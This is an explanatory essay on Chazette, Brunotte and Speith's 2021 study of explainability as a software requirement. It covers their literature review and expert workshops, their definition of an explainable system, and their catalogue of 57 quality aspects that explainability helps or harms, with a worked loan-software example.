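# Chazette, Brunotte and Speith on explainability as a software requirement: their definition, model and catalogue

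## The problem the paper addressed and how the study was done

A software system is explainable if explanations enable people to understand something about it, such as why a navigation app has changed the route. In *Exploring Explainability*, presented at the IEEE International Requirements Engineering Conference, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) treated explainability as a requirement that engineers should plan for, as they do for speed or security. The paper provides a definition of what makes a system explainable, a model that sorts the qualities explainability affects, and a catalogue of 57 such qualities that marks whether explainability helps them, harms them or does both.

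In 2021 Larissa Chazette and Wasja Brunotte worked in the Software Engineering Group of Leibniz University Hannover, where Chazette was doing doctoral research on requirements for explainable systems, according to Researchr's *Larissa Chazette* page. Timo Speith worked in philosophy and computer science at Saarland University, and the University of Bayreuth's *Dr. Timo Speith* page lists studies in both subjects. The three did not say who contributed which part. In *Explainable software systems*, the extended journal version, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022) write that they are concerned with software in general and not only AI, although much of the literature they drew on is about AI.

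### Qualities that are hard to pin down

Requirements engineering is the part of software development in which engineers find out, negotiate and record what a system must do and how well. A functional requirement is something the system must do, such as calculate a route. A non-functional requirement concerns how well, or within what limits, the system works. Olsson and co-authors (2022) call these quality requirements and give start-up time, access control and learnability as examples. Chazette and colleagues follow the requirements researcher Martin Glinz in defining non-functional requirements as attributes of a system or constraints on it. They use a wider term, "quality aspect", for both non-functional requirements and the properties that relate to them or make them up.

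Start-up time is easy to specify because anyone can check it with a stopwatch. Most other quality requirements are harder to specify. Cysneiros (2007), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Using Catalogues to Elicit Non-Functional Requirements*, describes them as subjective, relative and interactive. People disagree about what a quality means. One developer takes "usability" to mean long-term efficiency, while another takes it to mean that a beginner can manage. A quality's importance also varies from one system to the next. Qualities interfere with each other too, as when an extra security check at login protects an account but annoys its owner. Much of what engineers know about such trade-offs comes from past projects and was never written down.

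Engineers therefore write the knowledge down in forms they can reuse. A conceptual model is a diagram that shows what a quality consists of or what it relates to. A catalogue records how one quality affects others, so a team can use it as a checklist when talking to clients and look for conflicts before anyone writes code. There is some evidence that catalogues help. Cysneiros had six teams model the same problem, two using catalogues with a systematic method, two using them ad hoc and two using none. The teams with catalogues did significantly better. Six teams is a very small sample, but the result is in the expected direction.

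In *What About Catalogs of Non-Functional Requirements?*, Carvalho, Andrade, Lelli and colleagues (2020) found 102 catalogues covering 86 non-functional requirements. Chazette and colleagues observed that explainability was not among the 86. Many reviews of explainability research existed, but many of them covered only one community or application, such as recommender systems or robots. Few dealt with other system qualities, and according to Chazette and colleagues, earlier reviews had also left out the harm that explanations can do.

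Chazette, Brunotte and Speith asked three research questions: what definition of explainability would be useful to software and requirements engineers, which quality aspects explainability affects, and whether each effect is positive or negative, which they call its polarity. To answer them, they combined a systematic literature review, in which researchers find and select papers by rules fixed in advance, with two expert workshops.

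### Finding 229 papers

The authors first searched by hand through the publications of conferences and journals in computer science and philosophy, which they chose with advice from experts. They included peer-reviewed papers that were relevant to at least one research question and were published between January 1984 and March 2020. They started at 1984 because they date the first major work on explainability to that year. They excluded papers in languages other than English, and papers that only proposed an algorithm without discussing the theory behind explainability. They screened papers first by title, abstract and keywords (and the conclusion where those were not enough), then by full text.

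Chazette, Brunotte and Speith list the number of papers from each of the 18 sources at each stage in *Supplementary Material for Journal Article "Explainable Software Systems"*. The totals are about 19,600 papers at the start, 276 after the first pass and 104 after the second. The table below groups the sources.

| Source | Papers retrieved | Papers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops on explainable AI at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2017–2019 | 63 | 34 |
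| Intelligent User Interfaces (conference) | 1,158 | 18 |
| *Minds and Machines* (journal) | 724 | 17 |
| *Philosophy and Technology* (journal) | 259 | 9 |
| Requirements engineering (two conferences, their workshops, one journal) | 2,278 | 8 |
| Recommender Systems (conference) | 521 | 6 |
| *Big Data & Society* (journal) | 284 | 6 |
| General software engineering (one conference, four journals) | 10,981 | 3 |
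| Information and Knowledge Management (conference) | 2,789 | 2 |
| *Ethics and Information Technology* (journal) | 538 | 1 |

A third of the hand-picked papers come from three years of a single workshop series on AI, while nearly 11,000 papers from general software engineering yielded only three relevant ones. This supports the authors' complaint that their own field had neglected the subject. The definition and catalogue are meant for all software but rely on research about areas such as machine learning and recommender systems, which matters to a reader who builds, for example, payroll software.

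The sources include no psychology journal, although the authors say that psychology and philosophy have both worked on explanation for decades. They group the two disciplines together because, they say, both often publish in the same places. *Minds and Machines* does publish some psychology, including a paper on how scientists and children explain things.

The authors then used snowballing, checking the works that each paper cites and the later works that cite it. This added 125 papers, for a total of 229. They stopped when a second round turned up no new concepts, which qualitative researchers call saturation. They classified 122 of the 229 papers as general computer science, 44 as human–computer interaction, 38 as philosophy and psychology, 17 as mixed fields and 8 as requirements engineering.

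All three authors made the selection independently, and they measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa. The statistic corrects for the agreement that several raters would reach by luck. If P is the share of pairs of judgements that match, and Pₑ the share one would expect to match by chance, then

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters in a literature search because readers reject nearly everything, so they often agree by chance. If three readers each accepted one paper in ten at random, any two of them would agree on 82% of the papers (0.9² + 0.1²). To reach a kappa of 0.81, they would have to agree on about 97%. The authors reached 0.81 for the manual search and 0.87 for the snowballing. Both count as "almost perfect" on the usual scale, though 0.81 is the lowest value that does.

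High agreement shows that the three authors applied the same standard when judging papers, but not that the standard was a good one. Two of the four papers they kept from the main Requirements Engineering conference were their own, one with Chazette as first author and one with Speith among its six authors. That is hard to avoid when so few people work on a topic. The authors concede that judging a paper's content is partly subjective, but say they wrote a review protocol and discussed it before starting, fixed the criteria in advance, worked independently, and settled disagreements among all three.

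The search also stops in March 2020, and the authors did not update it for the journal version, published in November 2022. They acknowledge this as a threat to validity in a fast-moving field. They respond that they used newer research for the part they added to the journal version and had no trouble fitting their older results into it, and that similar concepts recur through the 36 years they covered. This recurrence is a fair defence of the definition, since people have long argued about what it is to explain something, but a weaker defence of the catalogue. A third of the papers found manually came from a workshop series that enters the search only in 2017, so the evidence on effects was probably still growing quickly when the search ended.

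### From phrases to qualities

The authors then coded the papers, attaching short labels to passages so they could compare and group them. In the first cycle, they kept the labels close to each source's wording. In the second, they clustered similar labels into categories and discussed them until they agreed. For the questions about effects, they added a third cycle, matching each category to a list of non-functional requirements from a standard textbook by Lawrence Chung and colleagues. Where nothing on the list fitted, they chose a name together.

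The published labels show how this went. "Could help inspire loyalty" and "decrease the likelihood of abandoning the system" were both grouped under customer loyalty, which seems right. Learnability is a looser group because it covers both learning how a system works and learning something from it, which are different design goals. The oddest case is the claim that explainability can harm usability, which is based on three labels. One of them, "not every software should provide explanations", is about when to explain, not about usability. The claim is plausible (the 2021 paper cites work on users overwhelmed with information), but the labels support it only weakly.

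To keep out stray remarks, Chazette and colleagues counted an effect only if at least three different sources mentioned it. This filter is sensible but modest, because a passing claim counts as much as an experimental result. About half of the 229 papers are also secondary studies, which work from other people's research, so three mentions can go back to one finding. The entries for harm to usability, understandability and user experience each rest on exactly three sources, including, in each case, Chazette's own 2019 paper on whether end users want explanations.

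Experts in the second workshop contributed six of the 57 quality aspects, which did not have to pass the filter: adaptability, complexity, extensibility, maintainability, portability and real-time capability. All six are engineers' concerns about building and running a system, which may explain why they had not come from a literature with so little software engineering in it.

The authors also did the coding themselves. As with the selection, they say that each worked alone first and that they met regularly to resolve discrepancies. They also say that kappa supported the assignment of codes, but both values they report are for the selection of papers, so there is no figure for how often three people reading the same passage gave it the same label. That figure would have been useful, because coding requires much more interpretation than selection.

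### Two workshops

The authors used the two workshops to check the results and add to them. Each lasted four hours, and about a week beforehand the participants received an exercise to do alone.

Six philosophers and psychologists took part in the first workshop: two professors, a postdoctoral researcher and three doctoral candidates, all but one of whom did research on explanation. Each wrote down a definition of explainability before seeing anything from the review. At the workshop, they compared their definitions with the competing ones the authors had drawn from the literature and discussed the differences until they reached a consensus, on which the authors based their own definition. Collecting the definitions beforehand was a good precaution because it gave the authors six answers that neither the review nor the discussion had influenced.

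The second workshop brought together seven requirements engineers, whom Chazette and colleagues call software engineers in the journal version. They were three professors, two postdoctoral researchers, a doctoral candidate and one practitioner, a product owner at an international company. The participants received four short scenarios about loan decisions, medical diagnosis, the screening of job applicants and accidents involving self-driving cars. They had to say which qualities mattered in each system and how explainability would affect those qualities.

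The participants received the authors' list of quality aspects along with the scenarios. The authors had removed the polarities, which showed whether the literature marked an effect as good or bad, and they invited the participants to suggest missing aspects. They admit that the list could still have biased the answers, but say they removed as much additional information as they could and encouraged people to think of their own experience. The six additions suggest that the engineers did think beyond the literature. But someone who receives a list of qualities "connected to explainability" will tend to look for a connection, and the exercise could not show which qualities the engineers would have named unprompted.

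At the meeting, each participant in turn assigned a polarity to an aspect and gave reasons, and the group then debated the choices. In the second hour, the authors showed the experts what they had found in the papers. The experts accepted every polarity from the literature that they had not thought of themselves. Their agreement could confirm the findings, but it would also be expected from people who had an hour to go through a long list with authors who had read 229 papers, and four of the seven experts already did research directly related to explainability. The polarities the experts assigned independently in the first hour are better evidence than their agreement in the second.

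In the last hour the engineers sorted the qualities into groups, which later helped the authors build their model. The authors accept that this sorting was open to subjective judgement, but say they tied it to classifications already in the literature and reviewed it among themselves and with the experts. They also worried that meeting online for only four hours might have limited the discussion, but they had planned breaks and clear tasks, and both groups finished everything. They do not list the size of the panels as a limitation. The closest they come to addressing it is their general argument that a review and workshops together give more robust results than either alone. That argument does not depend on the number of experts, but with only thirteen, a different set of invitations could easily have produced a different list of additions.

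## The definition of an explainable system, part by part

Chazette, Brunotte and Speith defined an explainable system rather than explainability in the abstract, because engineers need a definition they can turn into requirements. According to Chazette and colleagues, a system S is explainable with respect to one of its aspects, X, relative to an addressee A in a context C, if and only if some entity E, by giving A certain information I, enables A to understand X in that context. They call E the explainer and I the explanation of X. In logical notation:

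Explainable(S, X, A, C) ⇔ ∃E ∃I (by giving I, E enables A to understand X of S in C)

An engineer has to specify the system (S), the aspect (X), the addressee (A) and the context (C) before anyone can say whether the system is explainable. The explainer (E) and the information it gives (I) can be anything that enables the addressee to understand that aspect in that context. A navigation app that marks an accident on the map when it changes the route may be explainable to a driver with respect to that change, but not to a developer who wants to know how it weighs traffic reports. It may not even be explainable to the same driver in fog on a fast road, with no time to look at the map.

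### What the variables can stand for

Chazette and colleagues found nine kinds of aspect in the literature and checked them with the philosophers and psychologists at their workshop. The last column shows how many papers their supplementary material lists for each kind.

| Aspect (X) | Authors' example | Possible question about a navigation app | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system in general | Global aspects of the system | What can it do, and what can't it do? | 15 |
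| Reasoning processes | How it draws inferences for certain problems | How does it get from a map to a route? | 12 |
| Inner logic | Relationships between inputs and outputs | How much does a traffic report change the route? | 13 |
| The model's internals | Parameters and data structures | What speed does it assume for each road? | 11 |
| Intention | The outcome it pursues | Is it trying to save time or fuel? | 3 |
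| Behaviour | Real-world actions | Why did it just sound an alarm? | 5 |
| Decision | Underlying criteria | Why this route and not the usual one? | 9 |
| Performance | Predictive accuracy | How often is the arrival time right? | 3 |
| Knowledge about the user or the world | User preferences | Does it know that I avoid toll roads? | 5 |

The nine kinds overlap. Two papers each appear under four of them, and the line between "reasoning processes" and "inner logic" is hard to draw. The list is therefore more useful as a set of prompts for a conversation with a client than as a classification. The counts also reflect who writes about explainability. Most drivers would rather ask about the app's goal than its parameters, yet intention has three papers, while reasoning, inner logic and internals have 11 to 13 each.

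Chazette and colleagues define a context as a situation in which a person, a system, a task and an environment interact. Time pressure, the stakes and the type of system can all affect it. The explainer is the system, or a part of it, that supplies people with the information they need. The definition allows this information to take any form and gives none preference. The supplementary material lists ten types of explanation, including causal, contrastive (why this and not that) and counterfactual (what would have happened otherwise), and formats from text to audio.

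### What the authors took from earlier definitions

Much of this structure comes from two 2019 papers. In *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, Bohlender and Köhl (2019) defined an explanation and used that definition to define an explainable system. An explanation represents information about the thing to be explained, and any representative member of a target group who processes the explanation comes to understand that thing. A system is explainable if there is a means of producing such an explanation. The means can be the system itself, another system or a human expert.

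Their example is a navigation system that takes a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because it has received a message about an accident. The message log contains the reason, but in a form that only an engineer could use, so it is an explanation only for engineers. A symbol on the map explains the detour to the average driver by giving the same information.

In the other paper, *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) set out to unify the different things people mean when they demand explainability. Speith and Bohlender were among its six authors. Their definition also has a means and a target group, and it includes the context, which Bohlender and Köhl had left to future work. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) give its wording in *In Terms of Explainability* and compare it with the 2021 definition and two later ones, by Bersani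 and co-authors and by Schwammberger and co-authors.

Chazette and colleagues kept the idea that a system can be explainable in one respect and not in another. They complained that access to explanations "leaves open what exactly is to be explained". This is slightly unfair to Köhl and colleagues, whose definition has places for both the thing explained and an aspect of it. On this point, the 2021 paper's contribution is its survey of what can fill those places.

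It also replaced the target group with an addressee. Bohlender and Köhl had referred to representative members of the group, so that the map symbol could still count as an explanation for drivers even if one driver could not read maps. The 2021 definition drops this wording, so an engineer who writes a requirement for "drivers" has to decide whether it means all drivers, most of them or a typical one. Chazette and colleagues also merged the information with its representation. This makes the definition shorter, but Bohlender and Köhl had used the distinction to separate faithful explanations from made-up stories.

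### A diagnosis system, a physician and a patient

In the journal version, Chazette and colleagues broaden the explainer to include an "external mediator" between the system and the addressee. In their example, a hospital patient's physician uses a diagnosis system. The system shows its findings to the patient on an electronic dashboard, but the patient lacks the medical knowledge to interpret them, so the physician explains them in ordinary language.

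Under the broad wording, the system is explainable to the patient (A) because the physician (E) gives an explanation (I) that enables the patient to understand the findings (X) in the context of the examination (C).

Chazette, Brunotte and Speith then narrow the focus to self-explainable systems, which explain themselves directly to the end user. If the system is meant for physicians, it still qualifies, because the physician understands what it shows. It would not qualify if it were meant for patients, because it would then have to present the results clearly enough for a layperson to follow without a physician, avoiding medical terms if necessary. Whether the same software is explainable therefore depends on whom its makers intended it for. Chazette and colleagues accept this, and leave it to whoever applies the definition to decide where the system's boundaries are.

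In this example, however, X could be either the system's output or its decision, which are different aspects of the system. A physician can explain what a finding means for the patient's health without knowing why the software arrived at it. The patient then understands the output but not the decision, so a hospital that wants patients to understand both should ask for an explanation of each.

### Human experts as explainers

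If a person can give the explanation on the system's behalf, almost any system seems to meet the definition. A developer who wrote payroll software, for example, could probably explain a deduction to a puzzled employee, given a few hours. A company could then meet an explainability requirement by publishing a phone number for such questions.

The best reply is that the broad wording is stricter than it looks, because the explainer has to succeed in the context C. A developer who needs an afternoon to explain a system cannot help a driver approaching a junction. Bohlender and Köhl point out that even engineers cannot understand some complex systems, so sometimes there is no expert to ask, and they allow that some things may be impossible to explain by any means. They also accept human explainers. A manual is a good explanation of what a system can do, and people usually write manuals.

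This reply works for opaque systems and urgent situations, but not for the payroll software. That case needs the narrower focus on self-explainable systems, which appears in the discussion around the definition but not in the definition itself. Anyone who copies the definition into a contract should also specify who or what must explain the system.

Leue and colleagues write this down by giving the explaining system and the explained system separate symbols, and they call a system self-explainable if it is both. They present the separation as a change from all existing definitions, though Bohlender and Köhl had already allowed another system to produce the explanation and defined self-explainability in the same way.

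Separating the contexts is more useful. In their example, Bob tries to order coffee from a smart machine, fails several times and gives up. Later, when he is somewhere else, an app on his phone tells him that the machine was being cleaned. The 2021 definition has a single C for both the situation that needs explaining and the one in which Bob receives the explanation, so it cannot express a requirement that the explanation arrive while he is still at the machine. One drawback is that the new definition of an "explainable system", as worded, applies to the phone app, while most people would say that the coffee machine has become explainable.

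### Degrees of understanding

The definition's "if and only if" makes explainability a yes-or-no matter, but understanding usually comes in degrees. For example, a driver may know that there is an accident ahead but not why the detour is so long.

One can defend the definition by choosing X more narrowly. A driver may understand the answer to one of the questions "why did the route leave the motorway?" and "why is the detour so long?" but not the other. This works for simple questions, but less well for something like a model's reasoning, which people can understand to different degrees however narrowly X is chosen.

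Chazette softened the wording in her 2023 dissertation. Leue and colleagues report that an explanation there "contributes to" the addressee's understanding. They adopt the phrase because explaining is usually an exchange in which one piece of information is seldom enough. But nearly any true remark contributes something. "The app uses traffic data" contributes to understanding a detour, though nobody would accept it as an explanation. A definition based on contribution therefore needs to specify how much is enough.

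Leue and colleagues also include a goal, taken from Schwammberger's earlier work, which could set the level. If the goal is for a driver to decide whether to follow the detour, the explanation has to support that decision. But not every goal sets a level. One of their example goals for the coffee machine is customer satisfaction, which a free coffee might achieve without any explanation.

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) give a fuller account of degrees in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*. They describe understanding through six groups of abilities, which they illustrate with an AI system that ranks job applicants:

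- **Recognizing:** a hiring manager can read the output and see that an applicant called April is ranked tenth.
- **Assessing:** April can judge whether her rejection was inappropriate, for instance because it depended on a protected characteristic.
- **Predicting:** a careers consultant can anticipate how the system will rank her.
- **Intervening:** April can change her application to improve her rank, or a developer can change the system to make it fairer.
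- **Explaining:** someone can say which factors or components produced the ranking.
- **Designing:** a developer can specify the parts of such a system and how they work together. Training a neural network whose workings remain unknown does not count.

The later abilities tend to be more demanding, although intervening and explaining are on the same level. People can have a higher ability without a lower one, and they can have each ability to varying degrees. A requirements engineer should choose the ability that the addressee needs. For example, April doesn't need to be able to design the system to challenge her rejection.

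Leue and colleagues borrow this account but set a very low standard, under which a person understands something if they have one or several of the abilities. Taken literally, this means the manager who can read "tenth" understands the ranking. The abilities are more useful when the requirement specifies which one a person needs.

### Measuring understanding

Chazette and colleagues say that defining explainability through understanding makes it measurable, because researchers already have methods for measuring understanding, such as questionnaires and usability tests. Their focus on understanding follows a common emphasis in their sources. The supplementary material lists 71 of the 229 papers as stressing it.

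Whether a questionnaire works depends on its questions. Bohlender and Köhl distinguish genuine understanding from the mere feeling of it, and people are poor judges of the difference. Speith and colleagues conclude that researchers should rule out self-reports as a measure, citing research by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, who asked people for diagrams of everyday objects and found that they systematically overestimated their understanding. Asking people whether they understood an explanation therefore doesn't work, but asking them what the system will do in a given case may.

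Usability tests have a similar problem, because a driver can follow a detour without mistakes and without knowing its purpose. Bohlender and Köhl suggest measuring an explanation's effects, such as whether an engineer who receives it can find and fix a bug, but they warn that the engineer could also pass this test by being given the fix.

Tests of specific abilities are better, and researchers already use them. Speith and colleagues describe studies in which participants predicted a model's output on new cases, chose between equally accurate models that worked in different ways, or identified which values would have to change to alter a decision. They found no study that tested the ability to design. Because people can guess luckily or repeat an explanation without understanding it, they recommend asking participants to reformulate the explanation or make predictions across a range of hypothetical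 cases. Such tests seem good enough for engineering, although Speith and colleagues admit that, on a demanding philosophical view, passing them is only a fallible sign of understanding.

The word "enables" adds another condition, that the explanation must produce the understanding. A high score after an explanation does not show this, since an experienced driver may have guessed the reason for the detour anyway. A proper test needs a comparison with people who did not get the explanation, or with the same people beforehand. Understanding is measurable, as Chazette, Brunotte and Speith claim, but measuring it takes more work than their brief mention of questionnaires suggests.

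### Whether the explanation must be true

The 2021 definition does not explicitly require the information to be correct. Suppose a petrol station pays a navigation app to send drivers past it, and the app tells them that there is an accident on the motorway. The drivers have a clear but mistaken idea of why the route changed, and it is unclear whether the app counts as explainable to them.

Chazette and colleagues could answer that a system that gives false explanations is not explainable, because nobody understands a decision by believing something false about it. "Understand" would then already require truth. Bohlender and Köhl made that requirement explicit by treating information as always true and allowing only a representation of it to mislead. Chazette and colleagues merged information and representation, so whether their definition requires truth depends on how strictly a reader takes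 "understand". Their supplementary material lists correctness, soundness and fidelity among the measures of an explanation's quality, which suggests that an incorrect explanation is still an explanation, though a poor one.

Stating the condition would be safer, especially where the explainer has a reason to mislead. Speith and colleagues discuss such cases, in which a company may give explanations that create a false sense of understanding.

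In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) do require accuracy. They call a model explainable if it has an explanation that is accurate to the model, in language its audience can understand, and fit for its purpose. The petrol-station story does not meet this definition. However, an explanation can accurately describe how a model reaches its answers about heart disease even if those answers are wrong.

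Merry and colleagues also propose a way to check accuracy. They break a model into parts, and for each part they require a claim about what it does and evidence that the claim is true. Suppose one part calculates how age affects risk:

f(age) = β₁(age − 50)² + β₀, with β₁ > 0

The claim might be that risk forms a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at age 50. The derivative, 2β₁(age − 50), is zero at 50, and the second derivative, 2β₁, is positive, so the claim is true. A patient can understand the claim without following the proof. Where the mathematics is too complicated, researchers can get evidence from experiments, for example by removing a part and seeing what changes. The explanation must also cover how the parts combine, since someone who knows the separate effects of age and blood pressure still doesn't know whether to add or multiply them.

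A model that passes the test is explainable, but Merry and colleagues do not claim that a model that fails is unexplainable. The test is also much stricter than anything in the 2021 definition because it covers the whole model, and a driver who wants to know about one detour does not need an explanation of every part of the app.

Leue and colleagues go further. Their final version defines an explanation as provably correct information that measurably helps a representative of a target group understand something, in a given context and with a given goal. Under their definition of an explainable system, such a system must therefore have the means to produce this information about itself or another system.

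Leue and colleagues require the proof to come from correct models of the system and its context, but they concede that a completely correct model of a context is a problem, because models idealise. They also write in their conclusion that an explanation need not be correct or measurably helpful, although explanations based on false information are undesirable. Their definition therefore covers only good explanations that are unusually well documented. It would exclude a physician's true and clear account of a patient's diagnosis, because nobody could derive that account from a provably correct model. The 2021 definition needs a smaller repair, which is to require that the information be true of X at the level of detail the addressee needs.

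## The model and the catalogue of 57 affected qualities

An explanation can change how well people understand a system, but it also takes up screen space, uses computing power and may reveal something a company would rather keep private. Chazette and colleagues used their conceptual model to sort the 57 quality aspects that explainability affects, and their catalogue to record the effect on each.

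### Three ideas behind the model

The model's groups come partly from research on who wants explanations. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (2021), Langer, Oster and colleagues reviewed people's interests, needs and demands regarding artificial systems. Speith was one of the paper's three joint first authors. They distinguish five classes of stakeholders: users, developers, affected parties (such as loan applicants), deployers (who decide where to use a system) and regulators. Because nobody can consider every person individually, they treat each one as a representative of a class. A developer, for example, is more likely than a user to care whether a system is easy to maintain, and the interests of different classes can conflict. Other researchers still use these classes, for example in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025),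 which is about explanations under the EU's AI Act.

Chazette and Schneider (2020) had studied what makes explanations necessary. Their paper, *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement: Challenges and Recommendations*, is different from the similarly titled one by Köhl and colleagues. They used a survey of 107 people and a literature review to identify six dimensions: users' needs and expectations, cultural values, company values, the law, the system's domain, and the project's practical limits, such as time and money. Domain matters because, for example, an explanation may be a pleasant extra in a navigation app but essential in a system that supports medical diagnosis. EU data protection law requires some explainability regardless of a company's values.

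The third idea is the difference between external and internal quality, which Chazette, Brunotte and Speith took from an international standard for software quality, ISO 25010, and a programming book by Steve Freeman and Nat Pryce. External qualities, such as ease of use, have more to do with users, while internal qualities, such as how easy the code is to change, have more to do with developers or the system itself. Since many qualities concern both, the authors treat the difference as a spectrum.

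### How the model fits together

Chazette and colleagues merged the five classes and six dimensions into four groups, also called dimensions, and arranged them from external to internal. They put two qualities underneath as a foundation and four on top as overall goals. The table below gives the number of aspects in each part and their marks in the catalogue. The catalogue does not total the marks, so the totals here come from adding them up and counting an aspect as "both" if either the literature or the experts supplied the second sign.

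| Part of the model | Main stakeholders | Examples | Aspects | Only helped | Only harmed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall goals | All | Trustworthiness, acceptance | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Users' needs | Users | Usability, learnability | 18 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Cultural values, laws and norms | Regulators, affected parties | Fairness, accountability | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain aspects and corporate values | Deployers, domain experts | Privacy, customer loyalty | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
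| Project constraints and system aspects | Developers | Debugging, development cost | 17 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Foundation | All | Transparency, understandability | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 57 | 36 | 7 | 14 |

Explainability has only negative effects on seven aspects in the catalogue: trade secrets, efficiency, development cost, complexity, adaptability, extensibility and real-time capability. All seven concern the people who build or deploy a system, while users, regulators and affected parties get most of the benefits. This may be why companies are slow to add explanations that nobody requires.

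The last four of those seven came only from the engineers' workshop, without which the catalogue would have contained only three purely negative entries. The workshop was also the only source for maintainability and portability, which the engineers thought explainability could both help and harm. If a bank's lending rules change, for instance, someone may have to update the explanations as well as the software. Explanations that rely on pictures won't work on a device that can't display them.

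The foundation consists of transparency and understandability. Chazette and colleagues argue that many other qualities would not change without them. A driver who understands a route change may enjoy using the app more, and a developer who understands the code can fix it faster. But some effects do not depend on understanding. An explanation feature costs money to build and slows the system down even if nobody reads the explanations.

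The four overall goals are trustworthiness, stakeholder trust, confidence in the system and people's acceptance of the system. Trustworthiness is about whether a system deserves trust, while stakeholder trust and confidence are about whether people trust it. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith place these goals above all four dimensions because many other qualities contribute to them. For example, evidence that a system is safe and follows the law is also evidence that it is trustworthy.

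The four dimensions are convenient but rather rough. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith combined culture with law because a society's laws grow out of its values. This puts regulators in the same group as the people a system affects, although a rejected loan applicant and a financial regulator may want quite different explanations. They put privacy with trade secrets, under domain aspects and corporate values, although users or applicants often have the most to lose from a leak. An engineer who wants to know what applicants care about should therefore look through the whole model, not just the dimension that includes applicants.

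Chazette, Brunotte and Speith also repurpose Chazette and Schneider's dimensions. The original six were influences on the need for explanations, whereas the model's dimensions group qualities that explanations influence. For example, a law can require an explanation, which can help a system comply with the law but cannot change it. Chazette and colleagues describe each dimension as a perspective from which to consider quality, and the change is harmless if people read the diagram that way and not as a map of causes.

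### How to read the catalogue

The catalogue has one column for what the literature reports and one for what the experts thought. A plus means explainability helps the aspect, a minus means it harms the aspect, and both signs together mean it can do either. Most aspects have marks in both columns, some only in the literature column, and six only in the expert column.

The experts eventually accepted every effect that the authors had found in the literature, yet the two columns still differ, so the expert column presumably records what the experts thought before they saw the findings. That makes it more useful as a second opinion. Of the aspects with two sets of marks, all but eight have the same marks in both columns. In those eight, one column shows both help and harm where the other shows only one of them.

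Safety is the only one of the eight qualities for which the engineers added an effect. The literature column lists a positive effect, and the engineers also listed a negative one. The paper mentions that explanations can distract people in critical situations. For accuracy, the engineers marked only a benefit, although more papers report a loss than a benefit. This is surprising because the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability is one of the field's best-known claims. Perhaps the engineers were thinking of finding and fixing errors, or of ordinary software, which does not need a simpler model to be explainable.

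The catalogue lists harm to understandability as an effect of explainability, which does not fit very well with the paper's definition. The definition requires the addressee to understand, so information that only confuses people would not make a system explainable to them. The catalogue makes more sense as a record of what can happen when engineers add explanations, including bad ones.

### How the main conflicts arise

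In their supplementary material, Chazette and colleagues list the sources for each effect. These are the numbers for five important aspects with mixed marks:

| Aspect | Engineers' mark | Sources reporting help | Sources reporting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Helped | 7 | 15 |
| Privacy | Harmed | 5 | 9 |
| Security | Harmed | 3 | 9 |
| Usability | Both | 22 | 3 |
| Stakeholder trust | Helped | 100 | 12 |

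The gains and losses in accuracy come from different activities. An explanation can show developers that a model has learned a bias from its training data, and fixing the bias can make the model more accurate. Accuracy is lost when a team has to give up some predictive power to use a model that people can follow directly. A team can avoid this loss by adding a separate module that explains the existing model without changing its predictions, but the explanations may be less faithful to how the model works.

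An explanation can help or harm privacy. It may reveal that a system relies on something closely related to sensitive information, so that someone can remove it. But the explanation may itself have to disclose sensitive information. If a bank tells a woman that her joint application failed because of her husband's missed payments, the explanation discloses private information about him.

Explainability can also help or harm security. People who know how a system protects them can behave more safely because they no longer overestimate or underestimate its security. But attackers can use the same knowledge, and people can use it to game the system. For example, a loan applicant could make an application look better without becoming any more likely to repay.

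Chazette and Schneider call explanations a double-edged sword because they can make a system easier to use but can also clutter the screen and overwhelm people. They found that established usability principles, such as showing only what the user needs and avoiding technical language, could prevent most of the problems that their survey participants described. They therefore regard the problem as a relative conflict, which the requirements researchers Mairiza and Zowghi define as one that arises only under some conditions, such as certain design choices, whereas an absolute conflict always occurs. The 2021 catalogue would be more helpful if it made this distinction, because teams could then see which negative effects good design can remove and which they have to accept.

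The catalogue gives the same minus to two different ways an explanation can reduce trust. A poor explanation can make people distrust a good system, which is harmful, but a good explanation can also make people distrust a bad system, as it should. Chazette and colleagues make this point themselves, saying that trust in an untrustworthy system is unjustified.

### An example: software for deciding on loans

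One scenario the engineers received before their workshop concerns a fictional bank, Tresor Holdings, which people have often suspected of considering gender or ethnicity when it judges creditworthiness. The bank wants new software that tells an employee which factor contributed most to a customer's credit score and what the customer would have to change to get a better one. The employees are experts and can explain complicated matters to customers, who never see the system. The authors did not publish the engineers' answers, but readers can work through the scenario using the catalogue as a checklist.

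The most obvious benefits are in the group for culture and law. Explanations could help the bank justify decisions, check for discrimination and show that it follows the rules. The employee also benefits by being able to give customers better advice, and the bank may benefit if customers who understand a rejection are more likely to stay.

The catalogue also points to several risks. The explanations could reveal the bank's scoring method (trade secrets) or help customers game it (security). They could expose information about other people (privacy). They take time to read (user efficiency), and an employee may find a wrong score more convincing because it comes with a reason (user effectiveness). If the bank switches to a simpler model, its predictions may be worse (accuracy). The software will cost more to develop and will be harder to adapt when lending rules change.

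Given these risks, the engineer has to make several decisions, including whether the planned explanations can achieve the bank's main aim. Suppose a rejection depends mostly on the customer's postcode. The employee will see nothing about ethnicity, even if people of one ethnicity mostly live in that area. To detect this kind of discrimination, the bank needs to compare the scores of many customers. It probably also needs a different explanation for a different addressee, such as an auditor who wants to understand the system in general rather than one decision.

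Even then, the explanation would only help the bank find out whether its decisions are fair. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper about the construction industry, Langer and colleagues distinguish an epistemic and a substantial side to what stakeholders want. For fairness, the epistemic side is being able to tell whether a system is fair, and the substantial side is the system being fair. The catalogue's plus for fairness covers both, since the labels behind it include "inspect fairness" and "render decisions more fair". An explanation by itself can let the bank inspect fairness, but somebody there has to act on it to make the decisions fairer.

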